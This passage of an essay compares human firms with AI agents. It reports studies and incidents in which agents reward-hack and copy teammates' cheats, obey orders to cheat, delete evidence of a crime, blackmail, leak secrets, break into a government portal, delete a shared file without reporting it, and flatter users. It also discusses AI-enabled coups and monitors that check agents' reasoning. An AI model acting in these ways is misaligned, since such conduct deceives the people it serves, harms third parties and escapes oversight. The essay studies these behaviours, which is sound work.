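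A shared flaw is also easier to find and repair. An auditor who makes 10,000 test calls to a model tests the tendencies of every copy, while the same number of calls to human salespeople reveals a little about each person called and not much about anyone else. Once the auditor notices the mistake about basements, the developer or the insurer can correct it in every copy at once, whereas the manager of the human firm must deal with 1,800 liars individually. Copying therefore makes a firm's conduct more uniform without making it better or worse on average.

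### Staffing a dishonest firm in a day

Dishonest habits can spread from one human firm to another, but only as fast as people change jobs. Dimmock and colleagues report that after regulators expelled Stratton Oakmont, an investment firm with a reputation for fraud, many of its advisers found jobs elsewhere, and their new colleagues soon began to commit similar frauds. Anyone who wanted to build another Stratton Oakmont would have to find those advisers, hire them and teach others their methods.

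Dishonest firms used to have to find people willing to cheat or persuade others to join in, which slowed them down. A company that obtains a capable model without ethical limits can instead run 100,000 copies of it the same day, if it can pay for the computing. This is probably the clearest way copying helps dishonest firms.

A dishonest insurer faces other obstacles too. It needs a license, money to pay claims and customers who will take its calls, and a model supplies none of these. Its model would probably be an altered open-weight one, a few months behind the best closed models. An honest entrant can also expand just as quickly, because it no longer has to train a workforce or worry about which recruits will give in to pressure. It can therefore take on a dishonest rival's customers within days if they leave.

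### Whether copies stay alike at work

Identical copies may behave differently once they start work, because they see different things. Among people, coworkers influence each other's behavior. Dimmock and colleagues used mergers to measure this influence among financial advisers, who rarely choose whom a merger will put in their office. After a merger, a firm's Boston advisers might gain colleagues with a history of fraud while its Chicago advisers gained colleagues with clean records. Comparing branches of the same firm removed the effects of the firm's policies and its reasons for merging.

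Advisers who gained colleagues with an above-average rate of past fraud were 38% more likely to commit fraud over the next three years. That would raise an average adviser's risk from 1.8% to about 2.5%. When the researchers randomly reassigned advisers to branches 5,000 times, none of the results came close to the effect in the actual data. The effect was somewhat stronger between advisers of similar age or the same ethnicity, but the evidence for this was weaker.

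A later summary, *How One Bad Employee Can Corrupt a Whole Team* (Dimmock and Gerken, 2018), estimated that each case of misconduct led to another 0.59 cases through co-workers. Because that number is below one, misconduct of this kind should spread for a while and then die out, unless new offenders keep arriving.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found a much larger effect among AI agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Across 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test accepted only a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade tricks to get past the tests. Agents could honestly submit code that failed or report the faulty test, or they could cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer.

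Most of the experiments used the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Its behavior depended heavily on what was in a shared record of its teammates' work.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat and a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

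In one experiment, all the agents had the same parameters and the same rule against cheating. When working alone, 30 of 68 agents cheated after seeing a sentence explaining that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 that didn't see the sentence. Testing one copy by itself can therefore miss how copies behave together.

Vaid also put agents in networks of 256, where each saw the work of six neighbors, with no label showing whether the system had accepted it. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. How far cheating spreads evidently depends on the task as well as the neighbors.

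The human finding seems to carry over to AI agents, because in both cases workers who see colleagues break a rule become more likely to break it themselves. Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may take an accepted cheat as permission, which fits the large effect of changing only the label. They may also learn a method from it, which would explain why many agents copied cheats that the system had rejected. The study of advisers can't separate these explanations either, since an adviser might learn from a new colleague how to cheat or just that people get away with it.

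The sizes of the two effects are not comparable. The agents saw working code for the exact problem they had to solve and had no honest way to pass. The advisers risked their careers, and the researchers could count only the frauds that customers noticed and reported. It is also unclear whether being identical makes agents more likely to imitate one another. Agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases and cheats written by the experimenters in 11 of 84. This resembles the stronger influence between similar advisers, but the agents' code may just have been easier to reuse.

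The influence of a bad example is easier to remove from AI agents than from people, because a fresh copy of the agent can take over the work. An employer can't do this with a financial adviser. After seeing a cheat that had been accepted, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh copy took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time if the first agent had seen the cheat and 32% if it had seen an empty record. This supports Shulman's idea of replacing workers before their behavior drifts, at least for habits picked up during a task.

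Honest agents also influenced their teammates if they spoke up early. When an agent warned its team in the chat that the test was faulty, 20% of the agents who saw an unlabeled cheat went on to cheat. That figure was 82% if the system had already accepted the cheat. In another experiment with unlabeled cheats, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was one cheater and no warning. The number fell to 12 with one warning and to 2 with two warnings.

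Some models resisted bad examples without being warned. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. But it isn't honest in general, since it lied to suppliers in the vending machine tests. Anthropic's models don't always resist bad examples either. Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found the earlier Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did. Still, when a developer copies a model exactly, it copies any firm resistance to cheating along with any weakness for it.

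Copying amplifies whatever disposition the original has, ethical or unethical. How the copies behave later depends partly on how the deployer evaluates their work. If an honest insurer keeps a shared record that marks every completed sale as a success, one agent's false promise about floods could become an example for thousands of others. If the insurer checks what the agent told the customer before recording the sale, the agents are less likely to learn that lying is acceptable.

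## What changes when the workers cannot refuse, quit or report?

An insurer that wants to lie to customers about flood cover needs sellers who will tell the lie. If the sellers are people, some will refuse, some will resign, some will want more money, and one may send the sales script to a regulator. All of this costs the insurer money that an honest rival doesn't have to spend, which reduces the rival's competitive disadvantage.

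When the two invented insurers switched to AI agents, the loss of staff loyalty raised the honest firm's handicap to $40,000 a year. That figure is based on the rival still paying $30,000 a year more in refunds and fines. Suppose $10,000 of the rival's fines came from cases that began with a tip from its staff. If the rival's AI agents never report anything, the rival saves that money, and the honest firm's handicap grows to $50,000.

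In Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, Yudkowsky argues that corporations are a poor guide to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, partly because they consist of people with their own fears and limits. An executive may pass up a profit for the company to avoid personal liability. If a firm had a rival's chief executive assassinated, the people who took the legal risk would not receive all of the benefit. Even a tobacco company employs people who would balk at some orders.

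The tobacco example also shows how weak this check can be, since those companies found enough staff willing to sell a deadly product for decades. Workers' personal limits probably stop extreme acts more reliably than ordinary, profitable ones such as describing an insurance policy inaccurately.

### What reluctant workers cost

Workers want more money for work they consider immoral. Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, set up laboratory labor markets in which volunteers named the lowest wage they would accept for a task. In one market, the job included making a dishonest statement and reducing a donation to a good cause. In another, the work was almost the same but deceived and harmed nobody. Wages were higher in the first market and stayed higher as the volunteers gained experience. In Swiss labor data, industries that people rate as immoral also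 pay more, even after adjusting for many differences between workers, jobs and industries. Some other unpleasant feature of the work could still explain that gap.

A dishonest firm can, however, hire people who object to lying less than the average worker does. In the experiments, people who had earlier shown less concern about acting immorally took more of the dishonest jobs. An insurer that needs five liars can probably find five people who don't much mind lying, and pay them little extra. One that needs fifty thousand has to raise wages until more reluctant people accept. The wage premium therefore discourages misconduct more when it is large-scale than when it is small-scale, and using AI agents removes the premium at every scale.

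Responsible employers seem to enjoy the opposite effect. Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, recruited people for short jobs on two online marketplaces and told some of them, chosen at random, about the employer's social responsibility. On Elance, where a typical job paid hundreds of dollars, those who were told bid 44% less for the same work. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, where most tasks pay less than a dollar, the average effect was marginal, but the best performers gave up the extra pay they would otherwise have demanded. Survey answers suggested that these workers took the message as a sign that the employer would treat them fairly, which would give even selfish people a reason to prefer a responsible employer.

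For *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2019), Hedblom, Hickman and List founded a data-entry company and advertised jobs in 12 American cities, drawing responses from more than 1,100 people. Describing the company as socially responsible increased applications by 25%, about as much as a 36% pay rise would have. The people this description attracted were also faster and more accurate, and the researchers estimated that each unit of their work cost roughly 25% less to produce. They calculated that a company with at least 411 such workers could spend $1 million a year on social responsibility and recover all of it through better work.

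That calculation depends on a statistical model of how workers behave, and the jobs in both studies were short. The employers also advertised good works in general rather than a refusal to lie. Hedblom and colleagues mention a study by List and Momeni in which a company's social responsibility led some employees to misbehave more.

These savings and costs largely disappear when AI agents replace a sales force. A model costs the same per call whether or not the insurer tells the truth, and it doesn't work faster for an insurer with a good reputation. The insurer also employs far fewer people whose opinion of it matters.

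### Following an order to cheat

Workers can also take the job and then refuse a dishonest order. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) gave the same orders to people and to language models in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. In most of their 13 experiments, a player saw ten die rolls and reported each one for money, from one cent for a one to six cents for a six, so always reporting a six earned the most.

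For the main comparison, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language telling someone else how to report the rolls. The researchers gave these instructions to 975 other people and to OpenAI's GPT-4, and paid the human agents a bonus for doing what the writer wanted. Almost all the human agents followed honest instructions, and so did GPT-4. When the instructions were to cheat as much as possible, 42% of the people obeyed, while GPT-4 obeyed 93% of the time, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*.

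In a second game, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare their income for a tax, with 35% of the declared amount going to the Red Cross. When the instructions said to declare nothing, 26% of human agents obeyed, compared with 61% for the model. Both declared the full amount about 35% of the time, but the human agents declared part of the income 39% of the time, compared with only 4% for the model. A manager who orders a fraud may therefore get fuller compliance from a model that doesn't refuse than from human staff.

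At the rates in the die-roll game, an employer who wanted 100 workers to fully obey an order to cheat would have to give it to about 238 people, or to about 108 copies of GPT-4. The 138 people who didn't fully obey may matter more than the extra recruiting, because they all know what the employer asked for.

Real workplaces could produce more obedience than the experiment or less. The human agents risked only a small bonus by refusing, whereas an employee may risk losing the income they need for rent. Employers can also choose compliant staff and increase the pressure on them gradually. However, a broker who lies to customers could face a lawsuit or lose a license, and a volunteer who misreports a die roll faces no such penalty.

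Köbis and colleagues also measured how willing people were to ask for cheating, and the way they gave the order made a large difference:

| How participants reported the die rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train a machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

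The dial let people get the AI agent to cheat without explicitly telling it to. The 15% figure somewhat overstates the effect, because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so even a slight turn toward profit counted as cheating. Even so, a manager who gives an AI agent a sales target without asking how it will meet it is doing something similar. Managers have always been able to do this with human staff too, and the experiments didn't test whether people would have set the dial differently for a human agent.

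When participants had to write instructions in words, only about a quarter asked for any cheating. In the die-roll game, there was no clear sign that they asked for more cheating from machines than from people. In the tax game, they wanted machine agents to declare slightly less income on average (82.9%) than human agents (85.0%). In another experiment, participants chose an agent after seeing how agents had reported earlier rolls. They preferred dishonest agents of both kinds, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. Developers may therefore face some demand for agents that cheat.

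The researchers then tried to make the models resist by adding one of three sentences to their instructions: a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a reminder that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, or a flat ban on misreporting. They put it either in the background instructions that a deployer writes or at the end of the user's message. The flat ban at the end of the user's message worked best. GPT-4 became mostly honest with all six combinations of sentence and placement, but in the die-roll game the three newer models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) still usually cheated with all but the best one.

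Banning specific lies could help an honest insurer keep its AI agent honest, provided that somebody thinks of every important lie in advance. A dishonest insurer will leave the ban out, whereas employers don't get to decide whether an employee has a conscience.

### What newer models refuse

All four of those models are now old, and some developers have since trained their models to refuse much more firmly. *I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau and Fung, 2026) tested 16 models in January 2026. Each model monitored staff messages at a fictional bank, with orders to obey the chief executive and protect profits. It read that an employee had found evidence of fraud and gone to see the chief executive in the basement, and then that the employee was trapped there and bleeding. The chief executive told the model to delete the employee's messages. Each model faced the scenario ten times.

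| Times the model deleted the evidence | Models |
|---|---|
| Never | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, o3, GPT-5.2 |
| 5 to 9 times out of 10 | Kimi K2 Thinking, Grok 4, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro Preview |
| Every time | Nova 2 Lite, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 Nemotron, Mistral Large, GPT-4.1, Grok 3, GLM 4.7 |

The models deleted the messages in 105 of the 160 runs, and often wrote that they were hiding a crime. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 complied every time, but its later GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee in all ten runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never complied in this test, although it had followed 98% of the orders to cheat in the die-roll game. The two tests differ in many ways, but one likely reason for Claude's different behavior is that developers train models mainly to avoid serious harm. If so, a model that refuses to cover up violence may still tell a small, profitable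 lie about basements.

*From 8B to Frontier*, a post on LessWrong, also found that models differed widely. Some committed harmful acts in at most 1% of runs under every condition, even when told that no human would review their actions. In the same set of fictional scenarios, DeepSeek V3.2 blackmailed someone in 94% of runs and leaked secrets in 98%. Passing one test did not reliably predict passing another. The small model Qwen 2.5 7B never blackmailed anyone but leaked secrets in 49% of runs.

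AI workers can refuse if their developer trains them to. But a dishonest deployer can choose its model, so the average refusal rate matters less than whether at least one capable enough model will obey. The deployer can also search for such a model at little risk. An employer can't safely ask a hundred job applicants whether they would defraud customers, because those who say no could report it. But it can ask a model a hundred times, changing the wording until the model stops refusing. If the model is closed, its developer may notice these attempts, but otherwise probably nobody outside the company will.

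### Agents that report their users

Models sometimes report wrongdoing, even against orders. But in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the laptop of a fictional founder who was closing a startup and had paid himself $35,000 of its money, and in one run the model helped hide the payment. It sent 11 investors a notice with a figure the company's lawyer had not approved. When an investor asked why the amount was so low, it drafted a reply that left out the payment. It then replaced the record of the payment with a vague entry. It refused only when the founder wanted to rewrite old board minutes to show that the board had approved the payment.

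In another run of the same scenario, GPT-5.5 refused to send the notice. In a third, it sent the notice, found stronger evidence of fraud, told the lawyer, and later warned the investors not to rely on the figures, although the founder had told it to take no further action. Lynch and colleagues were searching for failures, so these runs show that the model can behave in these ways but don't measure how often it does.

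Such inconsistency could deter some fraud. An insurer whose AI agents handle thousands of calls might find that an occasional session refuses to take part or reports the fraud. But human workers provide this protection more dependably, because they have different consciences. If each of 20 salespeople has a 5% chance of reporting a fraud, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 64%. Twenty copies of a model provide no protection if it never reports wrongdoing and make discovery certain if it always does, so the protection depends on what the developer has trained the model to do.

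Developers have reasons not to want a model that reports its users. Lynch and colleagues say the leaks to the lawyer and investors show a concerning degree of autonomy. A model may misread a document or believe a forged one, and copies that share the same poor judgment could accuse many innocent people. An agent trained for intent alignment would also normally keep its principal's secrets. Regulators often depend on employees who report their employers, but a developer may treat the same behavior in a model as a defect and train it out. Refusing to take part is a more modest form of resistance, and developers can encourage it without asking a model to investigate its users.

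### Wrongs that nobody ordered

People who can disobey a bad order can also break a good rule. Morrow's *Order within Anarchy*, a study of the laws of war in the twentieth century, found that compliance varied with how much opportunity individuals had to commit violations. A single soldier can shoot a prisoner, for instance, while a gas attack normally needs a decision from above. Morrow expected lower compliance where control is decentralized or monitoring is expensive, according to The New Rambler Review's *Gaming the Laws of War*. When two governments have ratified a treaty, each can expect compliance only as far as the other controls its troops.

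In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that machines could behave more ethically than soldiers in war. He cites a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General on troops in Iraq, in which about 10% of soldiers and marines said they had mistreated civilians by hitting them or damaging property unnecessarily. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so. A robot need not have anger or fear, and because it doesn't have to protect itself, it can hold its fire until it has confirmed its target.

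The survey behind that report also asked whether troops would turn in a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian, and only 55% of the soldiers and 40% of the marines agreed that they would. Arkin suggests that robots serving alongside people could watch for violations and report them, which might also discourage people from committing any. On this view, replacing some soldiers with robots would strengthen a check that loyalty among soldiers had weakened. Arkin called the work very preliminary and listed reliably telling fighters from civilians as one of the unsolved problems.

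Arkin's argument covers only part of the harm that armies do to civilians. Arkin lists revenge and recklessness among the motives for killing civilians, and a machine may lack both. But the list also includes punishing a population and gaining a strategic advantage, which governments and commanders adopt as policies. Downes found this in wars where states had grown desperate or wanted to annex land. A robot without anger would still carry out such a policy, and would be less likely than a frightened conscript to hesitate or miss on purpose.

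An AI sales agent earns no commission, so it has no personal reason to cheat a customer, and it doesn't lose patience after many calls. The 1.8% of financial advisers who committed fraud in the study by Dimmock and colleagues mostly had something to gain from it. But AI agents also break rules without being told to. Several models in the vending machine tests lied to suppliers when instructed only to make money. *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to* describes tests published in May 2026, in which agents worked inside simulated businesses subject to European law on data protection and AI. It argues that neither the law, nor the deployer's instructions, nor the provider's own policies reliably controlled what the agents did.

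AI agents help an honest organization if they commit fewer unauthorized wrongs than its staff did, but their obedience also helps a dishonest one. Nobody seems to have measured which gain is larger, and the answer probably depends on who starts the misconduct in a given trade. AI agents could make it easier for organizations to stay honest if most misconduct comes from employees who cheat against their managers' wishes. But if most of it comes from managers who need others to cheat for them, AI agents remove much of what restrained those managers.

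### When a ruler no longer needs soldiers

Replacing workers who can refuse orders could be most dangerous in politics. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) assesses the risk that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power, including in an established democracy. At present, even a dictator depends on soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government, so a coup can fail because too few of them cooperate. If obedient AI systems can do these jobs, plotters will no longer need that cooperation.

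The argument concerns AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattack, and that has taken over work people now do. It is persuasive under those assumptions, because it requires only that an AI system obey whoever controls it. It also doesn't assume that soldiers are especially virtuous. To show how hard it is to train people to fight, Arkin cites a Second World War survey in which only 15% of 400 American soldiers had fired at enemy positions, although 80% had had the opportunity. Historians have since questioned the figures, but if the figures are even roughly right, many soldiers quietly withheld violence that their commanders wanted.

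Developers could train military and government AI to refuse unlawful orders. A firm refusal copied into every system might protect a constitution better than the mixed loyalties of human officers, which is the optimistic half of Shulman's argument about uniform officials. But Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely to attempt such a coup. These people are also best placed to have the refusal trained out of the systems they control. The protection would last only if no small group could secretly retrain those systems.

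### The people who still build the models

AI developers still depend on human staff, who can refuse, quit and report. For example, Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reports that hundreds of employees at the two companies urged their leaders to keep refusing the Pentagon's demands for permission to use their models for mass surveillance within the United States and for killing people without human oversight. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, the signatories believed that the government was trying to make each company afraid that its rivals would yield. They hoped to prevent this by telling one another where they stood.

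The companies' models can't offer this kind of resistance, because it joined employees of rival firms against a demand on all of them. But signing a letter falls far short of refusing to work, and the signatories could only ask their leaders to hold out.

A larger group signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" on July 28, 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The statement had 1,134 signatories that day, all of them at companies building advanced AI (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), and more than 1,200 by the next day (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

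The statement is weak evidence that staff can restrain their employers, because the employers largely agreed with it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it. OpenAI also endorsed the general aim as a company, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories did not ask any company to slow down immediately, and none threatened to resign. Experts told Nolan that a company slowing down alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. Staff who share that fear have a reason not to force their own employer to slow down.

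Employees could still exert considerable power, since a developer that lost several hundred of its best researchers would fall behind. That power depends on how much of the work only they can do. According to Nolan, Anthropic said in June 2026 that its Claude models were writing the large majority of the code added to its systems. An engineer can still refuse to help train an ethical limit out of a model, but the refusal will matter less if the company can give the job to another model.

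## Does reputation punish AI misconduct as it punishes firms?

If an insurer's AI agents never refuse to lie and never report lies, customers can still punish the insurer by leaving. This threat keeps the insurer honest only if someone discovers a lie, connects it to a name that will still be in use next year, and cares enough to take business away.

Lies about flood cover take a long time to come out. Suppose the dishonest insurer misleads 1,000 customers and 2% of their homes flood within a year. Twenty customers learn they have no cover, and the other 980 have no reason to complain. The honest insurer's $50,000 a year in renewals and referrals depends on customers like those twenty speaking up. With AI agents, the honest insurer's net handicap had already grown to $50,000. If half its customers could no longer tell an honest agent from a dishonest one, and it lost half its renewals and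 referrals as a result, the handicap would reach $75,000.

### What fraud and pollution cost firms

Firms that mislead investors lose far more in future business than in fines. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) covers 585 firms that the US Securities and Exchange Commission pursued between 1978 and 2002 for misrepresenting their finances. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million a firm. The researchers estimated that the reputational penalty, including costlier contracts and loans, was more than 7.5 times all the legal penalties combined.

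The estimate is based on falls in stock prices, so it reflects investors' expectations of how much business a firm would lose. It also covers only firms that regulators caught. An executive who puts the chance of getting caught at one in ten faces an expected loss of about $20 million instead of $200 million, and may decide that the fraud is worth it.

Polluters seem to pay the legal penalties and little more. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, compared the fall in polluters' market value with their fines, damages and clean-up costs. The two were similar, so little of the loss could be attributed to reputation. A summary by the asset manager Mirova, also titled *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, says the sample had 478 violations from 1980 to 2000, but known fines for only 148 of them. Brady, Evans and Wehrly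 (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, confirmed the result and then examined newer data. In the newer data, average legal penalties were higher but share prices fell by less, and the reputational penalty was still insignificant on average.

The difference probably depends on who gets hurt. A lender who learns that a firm's accounts were false can refuse it another loan. People who live downstream of a polluting factory often buy nothing from it, so they can't take their business elsewhere.

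### Customers who want the rule broken

Sometimes customers reward misconduct. New York drivers take their cars to private stations for a compulsory emissions test, at a price the state sets. Drivers of polluting cars still want to pass, and a station that passes them may win their repair work for years. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues analyzed 28 million tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010 in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013). About 93% of cars passed. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by 0.07 percentage points, which means about one in 100 of the cars that should have failed passed instead.

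The effect per rival is small, but several results point to cheating. Stations that tested only their own organization's vehicles, such as a police department's, did not become more lenient when other stations were nearby. Rivals also made almost no difference for cars from model year 2001 onward, whose tests are harder to manipulate. A mechanic can hide a fault by clearing the codes in a car's computer, but this leaves some of the computer's self-checks incomplete. The state accepted two incomplete self-checks on older cars but only one on newer ones.

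Strict stations lost business, because customers who failed a test were more likely to go elsewhere when the station had more rivals. Each nearby rival raised the pass rate at new stations about four times as much as at established ones. New stations had few regular customers, and 40% of them stopped testing within a year, so their stronger response fits Shleifer's argument that the competitors closest to failure give up ethical conduct first.

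More recent evidence from Chile supports this. In *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets with Externalities*, Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026) found that vehicle inspectors began to misreport results as soon as they had a competitor. Giving each local market to a single inspector lowered approval rates without worsening the service, and permanently cut vehicle emissions.

Together, these studies suggest that reputation protects customers from conduct they dislike but does little to protect third parties. Where customers gain from the misconduct, a firm's reputation for it attracts business instead of driving it away.

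AI developers sell to deployers, so the people a model deceives may be third parties to its developer. When an insurer rents an AI sales agent that deceives callers, for example, the callers are the insurer's customers, not the developer's. An insurer that wants its agent to lie about floods may value a developer whose model will do so, much as a driver values a lenient garage. The developer's good reputation among insurers would then not protect callers, who would have to rely on the insurer's reputation instead.

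### Who finds out what an agent did

The victim of an AI agent's misconduct may not notice it. On June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to documents tabled in the Australian parliament and described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on September 10, 83 days after the breach. The message went to an inbox for tips from the public, and staff opened it about 36 hours later.

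The agency learned of the breach, and who was behind it, only because OpenAI kept records, searched them and sent the email. No employer could review everything its human staff had done. Whoever holds the records can therefore find AI misconduct more easily than human misconduct, but anyone else may find it very hard to detect. An insurer that stores every call could find every false promise its agents had made, but a dishonest insurer has no reason to look.

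Checking an AI agent's records is a more reliable way to find misconduct than asking the agent. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave five of them cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. The institute found the cheating by having another AI system check each model's reasoning and actions for steps that the rules prohibited or that went outside the task. This monitor can miss cases, so the institute treats its figures as lower bounds.

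People who use agents do catch some misconduct. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public reports from sites popular with programmers, such as GitHub and Hacker News. Nobody has verified the reports, but an AI classifier rated almost four-fifths of them as negligible or minor and 121 as severe. They come from users, who were watching the agent work and had something to lose. But a stranger who receives an agent's misleading email may not know that an AI system wrote it, let alone which one.

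### Testing a model before buying it

A buyer can put an AI agent through many staged temptations before using it, which no employer can do with a human applicant. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on December 1, 2026, publishes the results of 17 such tests. One measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks by fooling the scoring system or crossing a boundary they should respect. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

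Some of the scores below come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, and the rest from Gray Swan and Faisal.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
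| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small gaps in this table mean little, because a single cheat in 125 runs would produce a score of 0.8% if every scenario had only one variant. The gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that developers can't train on them, but a model may still behave better when its input looks like a test.

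Such a table could replace years of experience with a supplier, at least for misconduct that hurts the buyer. A company that asks for working software and gets code that passes the tests without working has wasted its money. The effect is less certain for misconduct that hurts somebody else. Opus 5.5 did well in this test, yet in the vending machine simulation it saved its owner money by lying to suppliers. Gray Swan also scores models on dark patterns, which manipulate people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 30.7%. An insurer that wants to push callers into expensive policies could use the same ranking to find the most manipulative model.

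Scores are also less reliable when the tester isn't independent. According to InternetUA, most published safety data still comes from developers' evaluations of their own models. Outside testers would be an improvement, but they could face the same pressure as New York's garages if developers paid them and could choose among them. Bond rating agencies are paid by the companies that issue the bonds, and a study by Becker and Milbourn, cited by Bennett and colleagues, found that ratings went up when a third agency entered the market.

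### Whose name carries the record

A record of misconduct deters only if it is attached to something customers will deal with again. A model's name often lasts only months. Google's models score from 8.0% to 62.8% in the table, so a business that had trouble with Gemini 3.8 Flash has learned little about Gemini 4 Neon. Anthropic likewise replaced the fairly honest Opus 4.8 with the less honest Opus 5.

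A developer's name lasts longer and carries some information. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least in Gray Swan's test, so a buyer who knew only the developer would have done better than one who chose at random. But a deployer can change a model's conduct through instructions or fine-tuning, and the developer's name is then a weaker guide to how the agent will treat callers.

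The deployer's name matters most to the public. Someone whose flood claim fails will blame the insurer, whichever model took the call. The human evidence on reputation therefore applies best to deployers, which can keep one name for decades while the models behind it change. But deployers have a new excuse, because they can blame the old model and announce a replacement. This is more believable than blaming one bad employee, since customers may suspect that the other employees are no better, while replacing a model changes how every call goes. Callers still can't check whether the new model is honest.

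Reputation punishes misconduct least when agents deal with others under temporary names. When Opus 5 broke truces under a pseudonym in the vending machine Arena, its rivals could hold this against it for the rest of that game but not in the next one. Real agents could also escape their records wherever opening a new account is easy. Insurance customers are better protected, because an insurer that wants to start again under another name needs a new license.

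### Does flattery repeat the vehicle-testing result?

A chatbot that praises a weak business plan resembles a garage that passes a smoky car. The user leaves happy and may come back, and an honest competitor looks worse. Several conditions that encouraged leniency in New York also apply to chatbots. Many are free, so like the garages they can't attract customers with a lower price. Switching is easy, and new companies need users quickly. In New York, competition hardly affected pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners seldom changed stations, so flattery should be strongest where users are most likely to leave.

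Developers also train models on people's approval, which can unintentionally teach them to flatter, much as it made most of El and Zou's models less truthful.

The analogy fails because the harm falls on different people. When a car falsely passes an emissions test, the driver gains and the people who breathe the fumes lose. Flattery often harms the person who enjoys it, so users have a reason to punish it once they notice. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days, after users complained that it praised almost anything they wrote. OpenAI later said that users who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it. So people preferred the flattering version at first and objected once the flattery became obvious. Milder flattery may never provoke that reaction, and someone who loses money on a business that a chatbot called brilliant may blame the economy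 rather than the chatbot.

Complaints are therefore a poor guide to how common flattery is. Reward Hacking in the Wild collected 328 reports of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, which made up 9.1% of its reports. These all came from people who noticed the flattery and minded it. Systematic tests can find what satisfied users miss, and Gray Swan measured a sycophancy rate of 17.0% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. But if users like being flattered, a developer may gain nothing by publishing a low score, just as a strict garage would gain little by advertising how many cars it fails.

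### After OpenAI's disclosures

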